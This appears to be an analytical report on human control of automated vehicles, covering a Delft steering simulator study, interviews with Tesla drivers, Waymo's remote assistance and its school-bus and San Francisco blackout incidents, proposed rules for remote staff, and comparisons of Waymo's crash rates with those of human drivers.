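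### George and colleagues' simulator study

For years researchers mostly discussed these conditions in the abstract or applied them to past crashes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared how much control drivers said they felt while using partial automation with how they drove.

The participants were 24 Delft students and researchers aged 23 to 36. Each sat in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They drove along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the accelerator or brakes, and had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. After practising, each participant drove one trial by hand and eight with automated steering, four in each of two modes.

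In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time. The driver feels the system's intended path as a force in her hands, which she can follow or resist. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation gave up control when the driver applied more than a small force to the wheel, and gradually took it back after she had eased off for a second.

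At some point in every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had failed to detect it. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and that they needed to step in when it behaved unsafely.

After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether they and the car were working together, and how responsible, safe and trusting they felt. The researchers based the first five on an earlier list of properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. They also recorded steering and vehicle movements, and asked open questions at the end.

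The table gives the differences in driving behaviour in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results typically varied.

| Measure | Expected with shared control | Result with shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Driver's greatest force on the wheel | Lower | Lower by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Longer by 0.35 |
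| Number of driver interventions | Higher | Higher by 1.37 |
| Conflict between driver and system forces | Lower | No clear difference |
| Steering reversals | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | No clear difference |
| Distance from the system's planned path | Greater | No clear difference |

The two largest differences are the hardest to interpret, because George and colleagues measured them differently in the two modes. A reaction or intervention began when the driver's force opposed the system's under shared control, but when the driver took over under traded control. These differences may therefore come partly from the definitions. The time to collision is a fairer comparison, and it also favours shared control, though by less.

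Drivers also rated shared control more favourably. They felt safer and more in control, trusted the car more, and felt that they understood it better and worked with it more. The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Drivers felt fairly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between the two.

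Driving behaviour mostly did not predict how drivers felt. The researchers tested 15 expected links between a behaviour and a rating, and confirmed only one. The more a driver's force conflicted with the system's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This result had a p-value of 0.001, which passes a cautious threshold for 15 tests (0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.003). Another result was the opposite of what the researchers expected, because drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. Its p-value of 0.014 does not pass the cautious threshold, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it.

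The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so drivers' feeling that the car understood them came from how little the wheel resisted. A carmaker could produce the same feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car any more responsive to the driver's reasons. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a person has control.

The drivers' comments suggest why responsibility is hard to design for. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force a manoeuvre on them, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do. Some felt more responsible because they did not trust the system.

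The study has other considerable limits. Its participants were young, few and mostly from one university, and they could not get hurt in a simulator. The researchers chose simple versions of both modes and left out takeover requests, which might have helped drivers in traded control. The system also failed in every automated trial, so drivers had good reason to stay alert. The BlueCruise drivers instead faced a failure after the system had worked well for long periods. The study is therefore better evidence about how steering design affects an alert driver than about whether it keeps drivers alert for months.

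### Interviews with Tesla users

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, studied everyday use of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. FSD Beta was an early version of Tesla's more capable system, which also handled city streets but still required supervision. The researchers started with 103 interviews with users of either system, excluded four in German and analysed the other 99. The interviews took place over video and lasted 78 minutes on average.

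To assess tracking, the team used a program to search the transcripts for passages about four features: emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. The program looked for pairs of related words that appeared close together, such as "emergency" and "braking". The researchers then coded each passage by whether the feature had worked as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it.

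In more than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, the feature worked as described and the driver felt positive about it. Emergency braking and collision warnings had mixed results. One driver said the car had braked for a vehicle they hadn't seen, while others described cars that braked for no reason or failed to react to debris. Sometimes a feature worked as designed but still made the driver uneasy, as when a car stayed in its lane but passed very close to parked vehicles.

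The researchers assessed tracing from drivers' answers to direct questions about whether they kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility. They grouped similar answers and dropped any group with fewer than five drivers. Thirty-nine drivers talked about keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 about using one. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility. The other 80 didn't necessarily disagree, because the figures count only what drivers mentioned.

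Drivers generally knew the rules but followed them selectively. Many were more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, which they used mostly on motorways and trusted more. One said they no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Another rested their hands under the wheel and jiggled it when prompted to respond. Yet drivers did not think they could blame the car. "I'm completely responsible for it," said one, who expected to lose in court if they argued otherwise.

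Suryana and colleagues conclude that the Tesla systems did not fully satisfy either condition. Their conclusion about tracing depends on what the condition demands. A driver who knowingly stops watching can still be held responsible for a crash, as a drunk driver can. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm. Drivers who admitted letting their guard down often weren't, even though they accepted responsibility.

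The sample cannot show how common any of this is among Tesla owners. The researchers recruited people through online Tesla groups and through other participants, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Tesla had also chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, which should have favoured careful drivers. People who had stopped using the systems were largely missing, and those who took part may have wanted to sound responsible. Even these drivers admitted lapses, so the lapses are probably real, but their frequency and their effect on crashes remain unknown. The findings also cover only one manufacturer's software, from 2023 or earlier.

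### Whether present vehicles are under meaningful control

Calvert and Zgonnikov, who worked on both studies, make a broader case against present vehicles in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025). The paper reports a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, industry and government. The experts agreed that drivers' control is often not meaningful in partial and conditional automation, because the job demands more than drivers can do and drivers misunderstand the car's capabilities. Some drivers do not know which mode the car is in.

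The experts also thought that naming a liable person does not settle who is really responsible, and that driving tests do not prepare people to supervise automation. They proposed assessing drivers throughout their driving lives, with more simulator training, and recertifying cars when software updates change how they behave.

This is a reasonable summary of the concerns, but weak as independent evidence. The group was small, its members were invited, and Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the experts' statements are not necessarily their own views. They support the claim about drivers partly with an earlier analysis of Tesla users' experiences by members of the same research group.

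The case is also stronger for partial automation than for conditional automation. Calvert and Zgonnikov describe a Level 3 driver as supervising the car and staying vigilant, but that is not the driver's role under the SAE standard. A car that meets Regulation 157 could be under meaningful control through the people who designed and approved it, provided it can handle the situations it operates in, including those where the driver does not respond.

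### Building human reasons into the car

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis defended at Delft in June, Suryana (2026) tries to build people's reasons into a driverless car's software. Better drivers would not help such a car track those reasons. Suryana first asked experts on automated vehicles which reasons should affect a car's manoeuvres, using examples such as overtaking a cyclist. The answers depended heavily on the situation, and several reasons often applied at once.

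The thesis then turns such reasons into a form a computer can use. An additional software layer evaluates possible paths against the reasons of the people involved and adjusts the car's behaviour. It works alongside the existing planning and control software, so a manufacturer would not need to design a new controller. In the lane-change example, the layer could compare overtaking now with waiting for the motorcyclist to pass.

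The later chapters include the Tesla interviews and the simulator study, so they do not add separate evidence on whether drivers have control. Suryana concludes that data from the car can show some aspects of tracking during particular events, but that behaviour alone cannot establish tracing. For example, a record of steering movements may show that a driver intervened, but not whether she understood that she was responsible.

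### Measurement, conflicting reasons and many hands

That limit supports the objection that meaningful human control is too vague to measure. If nobody can tell whether a system meets the conditions, a regulator cannot enforce them and a company can claim to meet them at little risk. The Delft researchers respond by measuring parts of the concept and combining several kinds of evidence. In 2019 Calvert and colleagues proposed a scale for tracing that scores whether anyone operates the system, how far people are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their responsibility. Each of these four aspects gets the highest score any person achieves, and the lowest of the four limits the total. In a trial assessment, a car that could be driven by hand or by software scored only 2 out of 5 because the scores for both kinds of understanding were low.

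This is useful for finding weak points, but an engineer could supply the top score for understanding the system and a driver the top score for accepting responsibility, though neither meets both parts of the tracing condition. A better test would score each person on both parts and find the person with the best combination. Even then, the result would be a matter of degree. One of the propositions Suryana put forward for debate with the thesis is that people will never hear that a system is "fully under meaningful human control".

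Another objection concerns the word "relevant". The passenger, the motorcyclist and the regulator all have reasons, and a car cannot follow all of them when they conflict. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sees an ambiguity in the account and tries to resolve it. Citing that paper, Suryana and colleagues interpret reasons as expectations, meaning considerations that justify how a system ought to behave. This helps exclude whims, such as a passenger's wish to frighten a motorcyclist, but legitimate reasons can still conflict.

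A scoring system does not avoid the problem. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that overtaking scores 1.0 for the passenger, 0.4 for the motorcyclist and 0.9 for the regulator, while waiting scores 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0. Overtaking has the higher total, 2.3 to 2.2. It also wins under a rule that protects whoever does worst, because its lowest score is 0.4 and the lowest for waiting is 0.2. Waiting wins only if the motorcyclist's safety counts for more than the passenger's convenience. If the motorcyclist's score counts double, the totals become 2.7 for overtaking and 3.2 for waiting.

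Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which values a system should follow may also disagree about whether it meets the tracking condition. The theory makes that disagreement explicit but cannot resolve it. Somebody has to decide how much weight each value gets, and because that decision affects people outside the car, a public authority has a better claim to make it than a manufacturer or a passenger.

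Under the theory, control can also be shared among drivers, engineers, managers and regulators, which raises the worry that nobody is really in control. The tracing condition is meant to prevent this by requiring at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who use a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. Uber's operators could not have done this check properly unless Uber had told them that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

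This answers the objection in theory, but a company could meet the Delft condition on paper by naming a manager who has neither the time nor the authority to change anything. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company answerable, but the Delft condition also requires someone within that company to know the cars' limits and be able to act on them, for example by taking the cars off the road when heavy spray hides motorcycles from their sensors.

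## Waymo's remote assistants and the San Francisco outage

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver to handle situations it can't, but remote assistants can advise its software. They usually deal with a car for only a few seconds.

Much of the public information about remote assistants comes from letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Most of the companies said these staff only advise the vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries can only offer information, and that a lorry that got no answer would still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo gave a similar account of its robotaxis, while Tesla said its staff can sometimes drive the car.

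### What happens when a robotaxi needs help

If a Waymo robotaxi reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes, its software sends a question to a pool of remote assistants, and the system assigns it to someone who has passed Waymo's test for that kind of request. The software also sends questions when the car could confidently proceed but more information might help.

The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and she can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), she may confirm which lane the cones close, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Other requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is clean.

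The software keeps control of the car throughout and continues to reassess the scene. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. When an assistant answers, the software can follow the suggestion, delay acting on it or reject it. In a video Waymo published, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the car still cannot continue, a roadside crew collects it.

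The assistant then returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car, without watching any car in the meantime. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its assistants are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. The same is true of Waymo's assistants. For the rest of the trip, nobody supervises the driving the way a BlueCruise driver is supposed to.

### Remote driving and the effect of delay

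In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly, so connection delays matter much more than in remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending the picture to a remote driver and her command back to the car would therefore take about 300 or 500 milliseconds, even if she reacted instantly. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds and 6.7 metres in 500.

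Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an American assistant prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. The tool comes close to remote driving, although the assistant controls little beyond whether the car moves.

Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, for example to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla gave no figures for delay, but if it matched the 300 milliseconds calculated for Waymo's American centres, a car at 10 mph would travel 1.3 metres before a command took effect, which is manageable in an empty lane but not beside a pedestrian.

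*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises Waymo's overseas centres partly because of their longer delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the assistant takes several seconds to study the scene and answer. The report's concern about driving licences is more relevant to this job. Half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine licence, not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

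### Forty-three vehicles per assistant

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant must have been lower, because some of the fleet is always charging, being cleaned or under repair.

The ratio matters because a robotaxi company saves little by removing the driver if it has to pay someone in an office to look after each car. Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week, or 2,400 an hour on average. If each assistant costs $40 an hour (an invented figure), 70 assistants add about $1.20 to the cost of each trip, and one for every four vehicles would add more than $12. An extract from the newsletter Understanding AI, published by Human Progress as *Waymo reveals key stat*, called 70 a surprisingly small number with big implications for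 Waymo's commercial viability.

But an outsider cannot tell from the ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant how much the cars depend on people. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 assistants who were always busy would give 12,600 answers an hour, or about five per trip. With the same ratio, assistants who were busy a tenth of the time would give about one answer for every two trips.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a count of requests would reveal little, since the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies measure requests differently.

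These are good reasons not to compare raw counts, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would leave out requests that the software resolved by itself. A regulator could make companies' figures comparable by defining what they must count, as California has done for long stops.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

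On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs. Texas law requires traffic to wait. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Nobody hit a child. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

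Markey's staff argue that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. They also ask whether a slow connection or the assistant's lack of an American driving licence was to blame. A slow connection is an unlikely cause because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a slightly delayed picture would have shown them too. The assistant was in Michigan, so the error did not come from an overseas centre.

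The software can still reject some advice, such as a path that would take the car into a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist independently of the assistant. In Austin, the software sent the assistant a question it had not resolved, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo promised Markey that the software will refuse unsafe path suggestions, but that does not clearly cover a wrong answer to a factual question. The Austin case reverses Bainbridge's problem of the human monitor, because the software had little means of checking the person.

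Waymo could still make such errors less dangerous by having the software treat an answer as evidence rather than a final decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software estimates a 90% chance that the bus's signals are on, and that assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the signals are on in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants correctly answer "No" in 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, so after a "No" there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are on.

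That is far too high to drive past a bus loading children. A mistaken "Yes" would only delay the car briefly, while a mistaken "No" could kill someone, so the software could require a second assistant to confirm a "No" before the car moves. Waymo would lose some time at parked buses, but that seems reasonable.

The remote assistant in Michigan probably made this encounter worse, since the car had already stopped correctly. But five human drivers also passed the same bus without remote advice.

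### The recall and the federal investigations

Most of the publicly explained school bus violations did not involve remote assistants. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December.

The cause was a conflict between stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August update changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to make room while its lights were still flashing. Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars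 between 5 and 17 November.

The violations continued. The Austin school district had documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. The January incident came after the correction, as did another in Austin on 25 March, which the NTSB is also investigating, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

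On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the incidents, which should help show how many involved a wrong answer from an assistant.

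Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that there were no violations, because police do not cite every car that passes a bus, and schools were closed for part of that time. The NTSB has not yet published its final findings. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected them to take 12 to 24 months.

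### The San Francisco outage

Slow answers from remote assistants can stop many cars at once, whereas a wrong answer affects one car. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they mostly did so during the first hours of the outage. In some cases, the software sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its service was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

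Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, a fuller account in January:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark traffic lights |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
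| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and begins to park or recall the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to move it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays and stops caused by other drivers, so it overstates the number of cars waiting for assistants.

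Some public accounts overstated the scale of the disruption further. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing stops with vehicles. According to its summary of a city hearing in March, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

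The telephone line for emergency workers was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A police officer or firefighter can move a Waymo car, but usually needs the company's help. At a shooting scene in Austin in March 2026, an officer who could reach Waymo's staff got into a car and parked it in less than three minutes, according to the company's account in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

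### Why the queue grew

A company can run a large fleet with few assistants as long as its cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need help at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 cars send a request at the same moment, all 70 assistants are free, and each answer takes 20 seconds. The assistants answer 70 cars every 20 seconds, so they take 200 seconds to answer every car once. The average wait is 110 seconds, and half the cars wait at least two minutes, long enough to appear in California's count of long stops.

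The queue continues because each car that crosses one dark junction soon reaches another. Seventy assistants can give 3.5 answers a second, or one every 200 seconds for each of the 700 cars. If the cars take a minute to drive between dark junctions and send a request at each, they spend 60 of those 200 seconds driving and 140 standing still.

The table shows how this changes with more assistants or fewer requests. It assumes that requests arrive evenly, so real waits would be longer.

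| Assistants | Driving time between requests | Time standing for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 minute | 140 seconds |
| 140 | 1 minute | 40 seconds |
| 175 | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| 70 | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |

Waymo would need two and a half times as many assistants to remove the queue by hiring, and most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. The original 70 could also do so if the software handled two of every three dark signals without a request. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and makes them less likely to need confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts the company.

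Another solution is to put fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests began to surge, and by then it had to move cars through blocked streets. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for assistants who handle each car as a separate request.

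Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage was a failure of operational management rather than of software. But to avoid the queue, Waymo's managers would have needed to know how often the software would send requests in a large blackout. Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxi companies can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could damage roads and telephone networks as well as traffic lights, so marking the area as blacked out would not be enough.

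Human taxi drivers also get stuck in blackouts, and many San Francisco junctions were chaotic that evening with or without robotaxis. But 700 taxi drivers can all make their own decisions at once, while a robotaxi fleet that relies on one pool of 70 remote assistants can be held up entirely when that pool is overloaded.

### A sound division of labour or a hidden dependence

Supporters see remote assistance as a sensible way to share the work, because software reacts quickly and doesn't get bored, while people are better at interpreting an odd arrangement of cones or talking to the police. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares assistants to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. After a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according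 to the NTSB.

The arrangement also avoids some of the problems that Bainbridge described. Assistants don't have to stare at a road where nothing happens, because they only need to look when a request arrives. They can practise on real requests, whereas a driver with partial automation may go for months without facing an emergency. A car at low speed can often wait safely while a person thinks, which was impossible for the driver approaching the Honda in San Antonio.

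Critics think the word "driverless" hides how much the cars rely on people who know little about a car's situation. A remote assistant has a few seconds to understand a street she may never have seen, and she has had none of the preparation that Bainbridge's operators had before a shift. Waymo assesses its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage them to answer before they are sure.

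Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training. This is a reasonable precaution, but it could turn the assistant into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a badly designed question. An account of who was responsible for the Austin error should include whoever decided that a single "No" was enough to send the car past the bus.

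Another weakness is that the software has to recognise when it needs help. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways after several had driven into closed construction zones. If the software in those cars took the road to be open, it would not have sent an assistant a question about it.

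The supporters' account fits requests that the car can resolve while it waits for an answer, while the critics' account fits those that keep the car stopped until someone replies, as at the dark junctions in San Francisco. Waymo told the California commission that its cars wait at dark signals until an assistant responds. Less than three weeks later, in February, it told Markey that its software resolves most requests before an assistant answers. Both statements can be true because they describe different kinds of request. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing how often a car cannot proceed without an answer, how long it waits and how often the answer is wrong.

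Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that companies could earn more trust by being open about such limits. Waymo's record on this is mixed. It first claimed that its figures for long stops in the San Francisco outage were confidential, then released them three weeks later. At the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of assistants to vehicles, although it had published the worldwide numbers two weeks earlier.

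### Rules for remote staff

Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance. The proposal that has advanced furthest in Congress is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that a House committee approved on 22 May 2026. The proposal would require remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). But it concerns commercial vehicles such as driverless lorries, so it would not stop Waymo from using assistants in the Philippines for its robotaxis.

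A broader bill on automated vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed a House vote at committee stage by 12 to 11 in February (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Opponents objected that it would limit the powers of states and cities. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the responsible House committee would agree on wider legislation or whether the Senate would take it up.

California has gone further, with DMV rules adopted in April 2026 that treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Remote drivers need a special permit. Remote assistants need a valid driving licence and must meet training standards, but the DMV dropped a proposal to require permits for them too. This distinction follows the usual view that advising a car is less risky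 than driving it, although one word from the assistant in Austin sent a car past a school bus.

Other parts of the rules address the problems that San Francisco had during the outage. Companies must respond promptly when officials order their vehicles out of an area, and must report vehicles that become immobilised. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

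A limit on fleet size would do more to prevent another queue than a rule about where assistants work. Regulators could base the limit on a test in which a company simulates a citywide blackout and shows how long its cars would wait for answers. The company would have to tell the regulator how often its cars need help, but it could keep that figure from competitors.

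## Waymo's crash record and when a human supervisor makes driving safer

Uber employed a supervisor to watch the road in Tempe, and Ford requires drivers using BlueCruise to do the same. Waymo's cars carry passengers without such a supervisor. If they crash less often than human drivers do, a car can be safe without one. Whether a supervisor would make it even safer depends on how many of the software's errors she would catch and how many crashes she would cause.

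### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
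|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are based on the Waymo crash counts that these rates imply (3, 183 and 80). They include no uncertainty in the human rates, because human drivers cover so many miles that chance hardly affects their average. The intervals therefore account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

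The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, summarises two of them. In the 2024 paper, which covered 7.1 million miles, the team found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo reports 96% fewer crashes with injuries.

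The reductions have lasted as the fleet has grown. Waymo's cars have driven about four-fifths of their miles since the period covered by the 2025 paper, and the reduction at intersections is still 96%. Injury crashes with pedestrians are 93% below the benchmark, and those with cyclists are 86% below. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these with injuries, compared with an expected 169.

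### The choice of benchmark

Human drivers don't report every crash, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal regulator. Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records, then raises it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city, since busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs. The adjustment matters a great deal in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%, against 65%) because the human benchmark there is much higher.

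Comparing Waymo with the average driver is also debatable, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers caused half of all human injury crashes, an invented figure. Removing their crashes but none of the miles would halve the benchmark, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of careful drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

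Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Those features therefore explain little of the difference, though Waymo again took part in the study.

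### An independent comparison

The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurers' research institute, IIHS. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

They read the description of each incident involving an automated car and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, whereas Waymo had estimated how many human crashes went unreported. By their test, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

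The result depends on the researchers' judgement, because they excluded 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 incidents per million miles, well above the human rate. But they would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 incidents for Waymo's rate to equal that of human drivers. That is hard to believe, because many of the excluded incidents were scrapes and bumps at walking pace, and the police had some involvement in only 16% of the incidents excluded across all companies.

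Their human benchmark is much lower than Waymo's. In San Francisco they counted 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses, because they didn't correct for unreported crashes and covered the whole urban area. Comparing every injury crash in Waymo's own data with this lower human rate is deliberately unfair to Waymo. Even so, Waymo's injury crash rate is 47% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. The size of the benefit is debatable, but the choice of benchmark alone can't explain it.

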